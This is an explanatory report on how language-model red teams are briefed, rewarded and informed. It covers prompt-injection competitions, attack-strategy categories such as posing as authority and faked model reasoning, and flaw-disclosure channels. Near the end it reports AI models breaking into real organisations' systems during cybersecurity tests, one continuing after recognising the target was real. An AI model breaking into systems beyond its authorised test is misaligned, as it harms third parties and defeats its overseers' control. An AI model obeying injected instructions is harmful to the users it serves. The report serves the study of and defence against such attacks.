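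The study also measured how often attacks succeeded but did not count the types of attack. Feffer and colleagues suggest that examples help because they give the attacker a pattern to imitate. If so, examples could raise the success rate while making the attacks more alike. All the attackers were language models, and people may respond differently to the same text.

In one study, the kind of harm attempted mattered nearly as much as the target model. A typical change in the kind of harm altered the odds of a successful attack by an estimated factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. The main patterns also appeared when a leading commercial model wrote the attacks. If a red team reports few failures, its instructions may be part of the reason.

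### Giving every tester a different assignment

An organiser can give testers precise instructions and still vary them. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) did this at Google DeepMind with 225 human testers. For each conversation, a program filled in a template with a safety rule to break, a level of aggression, and a type of use to imitate, such as looking for information. Some assignments also named a demographic group that the tester should try to get the model to insult or stereotype. Testers chose their own topics.

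They chose this method because open-ended instructions can lead people to cluster around familiar or easy weaknesses, especially if the organiser rewards harms that are easy to recognise. To check the result, they compared their testers' conversations with those from two earlier exercises, one by Anthropic and one at DEF CON. They sorted the conversations into 20 topics by similarity and judged from a map that their testers' conversations were less clustered.

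The counts suggest that varied assignments changed which topics red teamers covered but didn't spread their conversations more evenly across topics. The three largest topics made up 56 percent of conversations in the exercise with varied assignments, compared with 52 percent in Anthropic's exercise and 43 percent in DEF CON's. The largest topics in the exercise with varied assignments were gender bias, racism and medicine, as we would expect from the assignments. Only 10 of its 3,976 sampled conversations were mainly about passwords and account security, compared with 476 of 3,883 from DEF CON.

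These figures suggest that varied assignments spread testers across the areas on the organiser's list but draw them away from anything outside it. They don't show that one method was better, because the exercises had different aims. An organiser who wants to cover the list and also explore beyond it could give most testers assignments and let a few choose their own.

### What people do with a working attack

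A briefing that includes a working attack may keep testers close to it, an effect design researchers call fixation. Feffer and colleagues discuss several experiments on how instructions affect creativity. Christensen and colleagues (1957) found that telling people to be creative could make their answers more creative. Mohanani and colleagues (2021) found a tradeoff between the information people receive and the diversity of what they produce. Neither experiment involved attacks on AI systems.

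In Tensor Trust, an online game released in 2023, each player wrote instructions for a language model that guarded a virtual bank account, and tried to talk other players' models into granting access. Players could read every attack on their own account and see whether it had worked. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the game's 563,349 attack records.

Within a week, players reused 10.0 percent of the attacks that had beaten them and 0.7 percent of those that had failed against them. For comparison, they used 0.03 percent of attacks from similar players that were circulating at the time but had never reached them. Most of the copying happened within a day.

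The next table sorts about 300,000 attacks by where the player could have got the text.

| Source of the text | Share of attacks | Share of successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player had received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| The player had received a similar text | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| The player was the first known user | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Others had used it, but the player had not received it | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

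Texts that players had first received from others worked four times as often as texts nobody had used before. An organiser who judged players by success rate would have preferred the copiers, although new texts produced nearly half of all successes. The game rewarded any successful attack, original or not, so players had good reason to copy.

Reading a successful attack mainly affected which text players used, and did not make them more likely to attack someone in the following week. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many attack types each player tried, so their results show that players copied attacks but not that copying replaced exploration. They also didn't control who received which attacks, and players who already attacked often did most of the copying.

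The near-misses may be more useful to someone writing a briefing. In these attacks, the model began its answer with "access granted" but kept talking, which the game counted as a failure. Players copied near-misses about as rarely as other failures, but they were about 2 percentage points more likely to use a related text after a near-miss than after another failure. This was nearly the same increase as after a success. A near-miss might therefore give testers a direction to explore without giving them something to copy. For variations that nobody had used before, though, the increase after a near-miss was too small to distinguish from chance.

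The attack records also helped players defend themselves. Players who returned within a week of a break-in changed their defences 78 percent of the time. The success rate of similar attacks then fell by 24.5 percentage points more against them than against other players over the same period. Chen and colleagues suggest showing owners a description of the technique instead of the full text of the attack, or releasing the text only after the repair. A developer could do the same for outside testers.

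### Inside information for government institutes

Anthropic and OpenAI have given some government testers far more than a description. In September 2025, both companies published accounts of their work with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institutes received early versions of the company's classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get around a model's safety rules. The institutes also received models with different levels of protection, details of how the safeguards fit together, lists of known vulnerabilities and the exact rules about prohibited requests. Testers could see the classifiers' scores during testing.

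The institutes found several kinds of weakness, including hidden instructions, coded requests and harmful text broken into harmless-looking pieces. One attack worked on so many different requests that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking it.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for the UK institute, which tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased safeguards and models with some protections removed, let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI fixed problems between rounds of testing.

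CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand the system before attacking the released version. The team found two new security vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

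The AI Security Institute agreed in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that inside tools and information had helped its testing. But neither company reported what an equally skilled team would have found without that access. VentureBeat reported that FAR.AI, another outside group, found three partial vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent in 40 hours. The institute worked with OpenAI from May to August, so the extra time could account for much of the difference in findings.

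Giving external red teams design details and lists of known vulnerabilities has the same benefits and risks as sharing them between red teams. Classifier scores show testers when a failed attack came close to working, so they can build on it, much as fuzzers build on inputs that reach new code. But the scores also make it easy to keep improving one promising attack long after the weakness it exploits is clear.

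Anthropic wrote that its openness helped testers "target high-value testing areas rather than searching blindly". This is useful when expert time is scarce, but if the company is wrong about which areas matter, the testers may repeat its mistake.

Inside access also changes what a successful attack shows. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers would lack the institute's information and would have to avoid being banned. By the end of the main testing period, attacks that worked on many requests required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed an ordinary user trying the same thing. Testers with inside access can more easily find a weak component, but testing without it is a more realistic check of whether the whole system stops an attack.

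### Starting without the developer's assumptions

A tester who hasn't seen the developer's list of risks may think of one that isn't on it. Ahmad and colleagues include independence among their reasons for hiring outsiders, along with knowledge of subjects such as medicine or regional politics. Withholding the list probably helps most when the developer has misunderstood how people will use the system, because a briefing could pass that misunderstanding on.

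Testers who receive no briefing still have ideas in common. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed people who attack language models. Many of their ideas came from group chats and social media, and professional red-teamers from different employers belonged to the same invitation-only discussion group. A developer who leaves a well-known attack out of a briefing may only be keeping it from testers outside these groups.

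Searchers who work separately may also spend their early effort on the same obvious idea. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes six AI research agents that tried to improve a program without seeing each other's work. Five of them found the same first improvement within two experiments. The agents that got further then took different paths but could not combine their findings. These agents were not red teams, but the pattern suggests a reason to tell testers about the most obvious flaw and ask them to look elsewhere.

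A developer could use both approaches by sharing information in stages. External testers would start with only the information they need to use the system safely, and record what they find before reading the full briefing. The briefing would come second because testers can't forget a list of known attacks once they have read it. For a short exercise, the developer could instead split the testers into two groups and give only one the full briefing.

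### No direct trial with human red teams

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) lists what information to give red teams among the questions the field should settle. The most direct test would be to randomly assign some teams to see other teams' findings, then compare what each group discovers. A short search of preprints found no such trial with human red teams, though one may exist.

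The closest experiment, *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025), used automated attackers, running up to 30 searches in parallel for ways to make an AI agent reveal private information. Without sharing, adding more searches helped, but with diminishing returns. When the 30 searches could pass on their best attacks, they kept improving for longer, but sharing at every step did worse. This fits the research on groups that are in contact only some of the time. However, the experiment was designed to find the most effective attacks, so it doesn't show which arrangement would find the most types.

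Chen and colleagues propose an experiment on people in which some see the full text of an attack, some see a summary and some have to wait. They designed it for the owners of attacked accounts, but it would suit red teams equally well. It would also be simpler than a trial of live sharing, where each team's discoveries affect what the others do next, because teams given a fixed briefing can work alone.

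Suppose teams without the briefing find ten attack types on average and teams with it find eight, with a standard deviation of three in both groups. The trial would then need about 35 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few companies hire 70 red teams for one system, although a public exercise could recruit that many.

The organiser could draw random groups of five teams from each half of the trial and count the different attack types in each group's combined reports, as Nielsen and Molich did with their evaluators. The average number of types per team would not be enough either, because the informed teams might all find the same ones.

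## Public red-teaming competitions and attacks that work on many models

Public competitions attract far more attackers than a developer could hire. Their rules affect how widely participants search by determining what they may tell each other and which findings earn money. Some of the largest competitions take place on the Arena, a website where the security company Gray Swan pays people to attack AI models.

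### Two competitions with government institutes

The first Arena competition, in autumn 2024, had 631 participants, 25 target models and $40,000 in prizes, according to Gray Swan (2024). Two later competitions tested AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the earlier one, held in March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the later one. The UK AI Security Institute helped sponsor both. Its American counterpart, now called CAISI, supplied judges for the earlier competition and advised on the analysis of the later one.

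| | Spring 2025 | Results published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Target models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In each scenario, an agent had a job, such as sorting email or fixing code, and participants tried to make it take a specific harmful action. The models were anonymous, and an automated judge gave quick feedback. In 2025, participants could talk to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it read. Hidden instructions worked 27.1 percent of the time and direct attacks 5.7 percent. The later competition allowed only hidden instructions, and in most scenarios the agent's final answer also had to conceal what had happened.

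Participants broke every model in both competitions. In the later one, success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants still broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, more than a third.

The number of successes against each model rose almost in a straight line as attempts accumulated. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies, so the line would look much the same whether participants kept finding new types of attack or reused one attack with small changes.

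*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes IPI Black, the competition with which Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios appeared each week until November 2. Participants attack models that have their safeguards in place, inside simulated environments. A person has to direct each agent, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

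Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacks on agents take more technical skill than attacks on chatbots did, so fewer people are able and willing to attempt them. The new Arena has challenges for beginners and training certificates, which may help replace the people who drop out.

### Why attacks carry over in one direction

After the later competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked 0 percent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25 to 64 percent of the time on weaker models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming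 Competition* highlights the same one-way pattern. In the 2025 competition, too, attacks on robust models carried over best to other models.

Some attacks also worked in many scenarios. In the 2025 competition, people could reuse one template by changing only the harmful request. The template worked in 58 percent of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 percent on Llama 3.3 70B.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. These attacks could also work on other models for a simpler reason. If attacks differ in strength and models in resistance, an attack strong enough to beat the most resistant model will usually beat the rest, whatever weakness it exploits.

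The scenarios may also account for part of the difference. The attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 came from the minority of scenarios where anyone had broken it. If those scenarios were easier to attack on every model, attacks from them would often work on other models too. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model to another, which Dziemian and colleagues say may have inflated the transfer rates. The researchers tried each attack only once per model, although many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally broken.

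*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, and in the later competition the most effective strategies differed between groups of models. Testing only the most robust model would miss some flaws in the others. Ninety-five of the attacks that broke Qwen worked on none of the closed models, but anyone running Qwen still needs to know about them.

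### Which developers need to know

If a participant breaks the most robust model and only its developer finds out, that developer can repair its own model, but every other model stays open to an attack that probably works about half the time or more. The transfer results are therefore a strong argument for giving each successful attack to every developer whose model it might break. This sharing also doesn't narrow anyone's search, as long as the developers use the attacks for repairs and don't pass them to their testers.

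Developers wouldn't benefit equally from sharing attacks. Attacks that broke GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on Claude Opus 4.5 only 1 to 5 percent of the time, so the developer of the strongest model would give its rivals more useful attacks than it received. A competition can avoid this problem because the organiser collects all the attacks and doesn't need each company to volunteer its own.

After the later competition, Gray Swan gave the participating companies the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full set to the UK institute and CAISI. It published the 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. A company therefore doesn't automatically receive the attacks that broke a rival's stronger model, even though those are the most likely to work on its own model.

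Gray Swan also offers to run its full collection against a model on request. A developer can then learn that its model is vulnerable without Gray Swan releasing the collection, but the developer would need examples of the successful attacks to repair the model.

### Whether competitors converged

Dziemian and colleagues looked for attacks that worked widely with only small changes by comparing the embeddings of successful attacks. They linked attacks with a similarity above 0.8 and kept the groups that covered at least three scenarios.

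| What the attacks have in common | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They present the task as a simulation | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| They claim that a new protocol replaces the rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| They use formatting to make false rules look important | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| They assign the agent a false set of values | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| They put instructions after harmless text | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

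The five groups contain 117 attacks, less than 5 percent of those compared. In four groups, one person had reused a single template. Only the last group contains nearly identical attacks by different people, and it covers just three scenarios. This is weak evidence of convergence between people, but comparing texts can miss attacks of the same type that are worded differently.

A language model labelled every attempt from a list of 27 strategies, assigning about four labels to each. In half of the attempts, participants argued that there was a legitimate reason for the harmful action, and in 41 percent they posed as the user or someone in authority. They relied on heavy repetition in fewer than 1 percent of attempts, yet these succeeded 3.5 percent of the time, the same rate as attempts that used the legitimate-reason argument. Participants may have neglected some strategies that worked as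 well as the ones they used most.

Those rates could also reflect who used each strategy. The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for roughly 88 percent of the activity, so a few people's habits could determine the result for a rare strategy. Because the activity was so concentrated, the competition also produced much less independent search than 464 equally active participants would have.

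Neither study measured whether people learned their methods from each other, though participants had the chance to. Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming*, an article for Gray Swan about the 2025 competition, describes a Discord server of nearly 7,000 people, where members share tactics and team up. By October 2026, according to Kahn, the community had about 15,000 members. The 2025 rules banned participants from sharing successful attacks until May 6, 30 days after the competition ended. On May 8, one leading competitor publicly explained several attacks, and anyone entering a later competition could have read the explanations.

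False reasoning, in which the attacker imitates the model's own thoughts, was a common strategy in 2025 and had the highest success rate in the later competition. It may have spread through posts like these, or people may have already known it or found it independently. In the online game Tensor Trust, researchers could measure copying because the records showed which attacks each player had received. Competition organisers could look for copying by recording when a method appears in the chat channel and checking whether its use then rises.

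Competitors can narrow their own search by reusing an approach that works. One competitor, who tied for the most successes in 2025, told Croft about using one general approach on every model until it failed on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The competitor spent several hours rewording it before starting again with a different approach, which succeeded in ten minutes. This is only one case, but the prizes gave everyone a reason to keep using an approach until it stopped working.

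### What the prizes paid for

The rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided the 2025 prize money as follows:

| What earned money | Total |
|---|---|
| High places on leaderboards for the number of successes | $86,000 |
| A share of a common pool for each success | $45,000 |
| Being first to break every scenario in a weekly round on a given model | $25,800 |
| Finding distinct cases in which a model refused a harmless request | $10,000 |
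| A newcomer's first success | $5,000 |

About three quarters of the prize money depended on the number of successes. Each person could score once per scenario on each model, whether or not others had done so. An attack that worked on 20 models therefore scored 20 times, but a second type of attack by the same person on the same model and scenario scored nothing. These rules are good for finding attacks that work on many models, which developers badly need to know about, but they give people little reason to look for a second flaw once they have found one.

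At least four people tied for first place with 924 successes. That equals 44 scenarios times 21 models, so it may be the highest possible score. If so, finding more types of attack could not have improved their positions, which depended on speed.

The common pool didn't encourage variety either, because it paid the same amount for popular and unusual attacks. In Gray Swan's example, $15,000 divided among 3,000 successes would be $5 each. If the number of successes doubled, the payment for every attack would fall to $2.50.

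Prizes for being first can lead people to hurry. *Gray Swan AI*, a participant's account of the 2024 competition, describes everyone racing to break as many models as possible because each "first break" won a prize. In 2025, a person had to break every scenario in the round to win a prize for being first, but could use the same attack throughout. Only the prizes for refusals of harmless requests required findings to differ from each other. Judges were evidently willing to decide which refusals counted as distinct, so they could try doing the same for attacks.

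Other competitions have rewarded interesting or difficult attacks. At DEF CON in 2025, Gray Swan offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that judges found most interesting. Microsoft gave more points for harder levels in a prompt injection contest, which rewarded people for moving on from easy targets. Neither rule guarantees new types of attack, since judges may find a familiar attack interesting and a known method may work on a hard level.

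### Credit for being first

Philosophers of science have studied how rewards affect which projects people choose. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher imagines scientists choosing between two methods of working out the structure of an important molecule. The community might do better by dividing its effort than by having everyone use the more promising method. Scientists who want credit have a reason to spread out, because each is less likely to get it when many others use the same method.

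In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argues that the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first suits science, because a second discovery of the same thing usually brings society little extra benefit. A second report of the same flaw often adds little too, but a report of a different flaw is valuable, so the organiser of a competition has to decide what a participant must be first to find to earn credit.

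Suppose ten testers each choose between a familiar area and a new one, and each area contains one flaw. A tester has a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw in the familiar area and a 20 percent chance in the new one. The testers work independently and care only about money. If every success earns $1,000, a tester would earn an average of $500 in the familiar area and $200 in the new one, so all ten choose the familiar area.

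Now suppose the organiser pays $1,000 only for the first report of each flaw, and everyone who finds a flaw is equally likely to report it first. With n testers in an area, each of whom has a probability p of finding the flaw, each can expect to earn:

$1,000 × (1 − (1 − p)^n) / n

With six testers in the familiar area and four in the new one, each tester expects $164 in the familiar area or $148 in the new one. A tester who moved to the familiar area would expect $142 instead of $148, and one who moved to the new area would expect $134 instead of $164, so nobody has a reason to switch.

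| Payment rule | Testers in familiar area | Testers in new area | Average number of flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 for every success | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| $1,000 for the first report of each flaw | 6 | 4 | 1.57 |
| $1,000 for the first report in the familiar area, $1,800 in the new one | 4 | 6 | 1.68 |

Paying only for the first report raises the average from 1.00 to 1.57, but still leaves too many people in the familiar area. A larger prize for the new area produces the best division of people between the two areas in this example. A real organiser wouldn't know the probabilities, but could count the attempts in each area and raise the prize where there are few.

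The prize has to be for a particular flaw. If a single prize goes to the first person to break the system by any method, all ten testers have reason to go back to the familiar area, where each is more likely to succeed. A prize for being first to break a scenario has much the same effect, because any type of attack can win it.

Paying only for first reports has drawbacks too. Participants may do good work and earn nothing because someone else reported the same flaw an hour earlier. They also have a reason to hide partial findings that another tester could use, and to make small variations look like new discoveries. The organiser could pay smaller amounts for useful facts and unfinished attacks. It could also announce when someone has claimed a flaw, without publishing the attack, so that others don't keep looking for a flaw that no longer earns a prize.

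Secrecy rules also affect the search for attacks. The 30-day ban in 2025 was a form of staged sharing for finished attacks, though people could still exchange general tactics during the competition. Participants in Gray Swan's private competitions sign non-disclosure agreements, which can prevent copying and keep dangerous attacks from spreading. But if the agreements also keep findings from other developers, only the company that made a very robust unreleased model might learn of an attack on it. The agreements could avoid this by letting the organiser warn other developers whose models the attack is likely to break.

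## How flaws are reported between laboratories, evaluators and governments

An attack that works on one company's model often works on others, so the first company to learn of it is rarely the only one that needs to act. By 2026, developers and outside evaluators had set up or proposed several ways to report such attacks. They designed these channels mainly for the people who fix models and paid less attention to how the reports affect people still looking for flaws.

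### A standard report and an office to route it

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 authors. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers who find a flaw either don't report it or tell only one developer, overlooking other companies with the same problem. Researchers often don't know what to report or to whom, and a developer's terms of service may forbid the methods they used.

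The proposal starts with a standard form in which the researcher names the system, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and lists the policies it violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the researcher should also report how often relevant prompts produce the bad answer.

A Disclosure Coordination Center would then send the report to everyone the flaw affects. If someone got the email assistant to show a malicious link, the centre could alert the assistant's maker, the developer of the underlying model and other companies whose assistants read mail. A researcher working alone would struggle to identify them all, because companies often build a model into their products without saying so publicly.

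Such a centre could also measure coverage, although Longpre and Appel don't propose this. It would receive reports from people who hadn't seen each other's work, as capture–recapture estimates require.

### What the largest developers tell each other

The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about serious risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and dangerous capabilities such as skill at cyberattacks.

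In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the details of how companies used the agreement were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* provided some of those details in February 2026. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and used the agreement to develop test data on requests that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. The update doesn't give the number of findings or the time between discovery and sharing, so outsiders can't judge how fast the channel works.

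Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. Permitted uses include improving safeguards, training models to close known gaps, and designing evaluations and red-teaming exercises. The people who fix a company's models and its red team can therefore receive the same collection of jailbreaks on the same day. If all six companies build their tests from that collection, they may all become good at checking for the same attacks.

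The forum plans to try sharing information about flaws with other leading developers. Until it does, a company outside the forum has to learn of a flaw some other way, even if its model is just as vulnerable.

### Evaluators with their own disclosure rules

Outside evaluators have also begun to set common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, wrote a standard, AEF-1, that requires its users to publish and follow a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce designed its policy, dated August 27, 2026, to meet this requirement.

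Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce generally tells the affected developer about a new security vulnerability before telling the public. If the system is already in public use, Transluce will usually publish within 60 days, unless the developer is genuinely trying to fix the flaw and both sides agree to wait longer. Transluce may also warn other developers if it believes the flaw affects their systems.

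Transluce treats most other flaws, such as flattery or deception, case by case. A waiting period before disclosing that a model flatters its users may protect only the developer's reputation. There may be no known way to fix the model, and people could use the information in the meantime to choose a safer product.

The policy also lets Transluce withhold some attacks from the developer so that it can check later whether a repair works. Suppose Transluce has 20 prompts that exploit one weakness and gives the developer 15. If the developer only teaches its model to recognise those 15, some of the other five will probably still succeed. SecureBio, an evaluator of biological risks that helped write AEF-1, similarly keeps a private set of test tasks and gives developers summary scores so that they can't train for particular questions.

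Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, announced on July 27, 2026, mainly funds the search for flaws. Siva Kumar describes unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories, with no required results, and a separate network of specialists who join Microsoft's red-teaming work directly. The University of Washington received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026). The announcement sets no rules for sharing findings with other developers. Unrestricted gifts may still lead to more varied findings than a disclosure rule would, because the researchers choose their own questions. The specialists may have less freedom if Microsoft briefs them all the same way.

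### Whether repairers and searchers hear at different times

Developers of similar models need to hear about a flaw quickly, because their users remain exposed until it is fixed. Testers may try a wider range of attacks if they hear about it later, because they won't have a successful attack to copy. These needs conflict only when both groups receive the same information at the same time.

| Channel | What it passes on | Who receives it | Timing | People still searching |
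|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination centre, proposed by Longpre and Appel | A standard report with steps to reproduce the flaw | Companies the flaw affects | After a researcher files a report | May hear through an affected company |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Six member companies | Ongoing, with no published deadline | Members may use it for red teaming at once |
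| Transluce's policy | Security vulnerabilities, and other flaws case by case | Affected developers, then the public | Usually public within 60 days | Outsiders usually wait for publication |
| Microsoft's alliance | Money, and a role in testing for some specialists | 18 university laboratories and a network of specialists | No schedule for sharing findings | Funded laboratories choose their own questions |

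Transluce's policy comes closest to treating the two groups differently, but its 60-day period is meant to allow time for repairs and isn't tied to anyone's testing schedule. Another team that starts a three-week exercise ten days after Transluce notifies the developer can finish before the flaw becomes public, but if it starts on day 50, the flaw may become public halfway through.

The delay also works only for testers outside the affected companies. The policy doesn't stop a developer that hears from Transluce on Monday from briefing its own red team on Tuesday. The developer could instead send the report to the people making the repair and let its testers read it later. A few testers would still need to check the repair, but they could be different people from those looking for new flaws.

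The Linux kernel developers' rule is to publish the flaw but withhold the reproducer, which restricts what is shared instead of who receives it. None of these channels does both by giving people fixing the flaw the whole attack immediately and giving people searching for flaws only part of it until their first search is over.

### Misuse, trade secrets and legal risk

Developers and evaluators also limit sharing for reasons that have nothing to do with how widely people search.

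The most obvious reason to withhold details is to prevent misuse. Transluce may withhold details that would help malicious people more than defenders, especially when a model's weights are public and its developer can't repair copies already downloaded. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), also recommends withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil a test. The risk of misuse is mostly a reason not to circulate working attacks, and applies less to descriptions of the weakness.

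Trade secrecy protects information about how a company built its system. SecureBio lets developers mark confidential business information before it publishes a report, but they can't use this to remove unfavourable results. The Frontier Model Forum had to design its exchange to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, because its members are competitors. A company worried about secrecy might be willing to share an attack but not to explain the filter that failed to stop it.

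Legal risk can make a company reluctant to admit that anything happened. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, a formal notice to a government after a serious event. It warns that companies will share less voluntarily if taking part can trigger a duty to report. The Forum's members have an interest in avoiding such duties, but legal risk can also deter independent researchers, who may fear action from developers. Longpre and Appel propose a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

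Transluce may skip advance notice for developers that offer no such protection or have a record of retaliation. This gives developers a reason to offer protection and avoid retaliating, but their users may be harmed if a flaw becomes public before it is fixed. When a developer grants Transluce special access, non-disclosure agreements can override Transluce's usual practices, so other developers may get no warning, as with Gray Swan's private competitions.

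Legal risk and the danger of publishing an attack are separate reasons to limit sharing. A safe harbour can protect researchers from lawsuits, but it doesn't make a dangerous attack safe to publish, and researchers could still be sued over a report that leaves the attack out. Anyone who limits sharing should therefore say which reason applies, so that others know what would allow the rest to be released.

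### One testing company and four developers

In 2026, several competing developers needed the same warning from Irregular, a company that tested models for all of them. Irregular runs simulated cyberattacks to assess models before release. In one kind of exercise, a model has to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve hidden information.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations, mostly believing that these were part of the exercise. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but after a misunderstanding with Irregular, the test machines were connected to the internet. In one exercise, the made-up company shared its name with a real web domain. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also broke into real systems during Irregular's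 tests.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic reported in July takes place |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses a separate case, in which its models escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic starts reviewing its records, stops its cybersecurity tests and finds three incidents |
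| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| July 30 | Anthropic tells the public |
| August 4 | OpenAI tells the public |
| By August 7 | Meta confirms an incident |
| September 18 | Google confirms its incidents |

The dates for OpenAI come from its own account (OpenAI, 2026). Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google confirmed its incidents after a story in the *Wall Street Journal*, and that Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, also writes that Irregular told four developers. By Anthropic's account, however, the first warning went from Anthropic to Irregular.

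The public took much longer to learn the full extent of the incidents. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on August 7 Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether any other clients were affected. Google's confirmation came six weeks later. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company timed its report to follow its customers' statements, out of respect for their disclosure processes. A vendor has good reason to protect its customers' confidences, but doing so here let the slowest customer determine when the public learned how far the problem had spread.

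### Whether it was one issue

Irregular describes the incidents as one underlying issue that began with a single test scenario. Anthropic writes that its three incidents each involved a different scenario. Both descriptions can be partly right, depending on what counts as one flaw. Disconnecting the machines from the internet would have prevented all the break-ins, so by the repair rule they had a common flaw. Renaming the made-up company would have prevented only some of them.

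Constantin concludes that the case is mainly about managing a supplier rather than about what the models can do. That reasonably explains how the models got online, but they behaved differently once there. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and continued its attack. A newer Anthropic model stopped when it realised its target was real, and Sabin reports that Google's model did too. A developer told only about the open connection might have checked Irregular's settings without asking how its own model would behave.

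In November, EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reported that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the company had not configured its isolation controls for the tests and had corrected this the same day. Since the incidents went back at least to April, he must have meant the day Irregular learned of the error.

### What faster sharing would have changed

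OpenAI heard from Irregular only five days after Anthropic found the incidents, so immediate sharing would have warned it at most five days sooner. No break-in has a published date within those five days, although OpenAI's account doesn't date its own incident.

The much longer delay was in noticing the problem. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July took place in April, about three months before its review, and Google's break-ins happened during that time. Faster sharing would not have helped in those months, because nobody had anything to share. If somebody had spotted the problem in April and told all of Irregular's customers, Google could probably have avoided the break-ins.

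These incidents were hard to spot. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading 1,000 random records would have had only a 4 percent chance of seeing one. If every developer's tests failed at that rate, a developer with 10,000 runs would have a 35 percent chance of having at least one such run, and four developers that pooled 40,000 runs would have an 82 percent chance. Sharing records of minor oddities could therefore reveal a rare problem before any one company has enough evidence to recognise it. Irregular was in the best position to do this because it ran the tests for all four.

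OpenAI's public report about Hugging Face probably did more than any private warning. Because of the report, Anthropic began a review two days later to look for similar behaviour by its own models, and found incidents with a different cause. The published failure was a useful guide for people checking old records.

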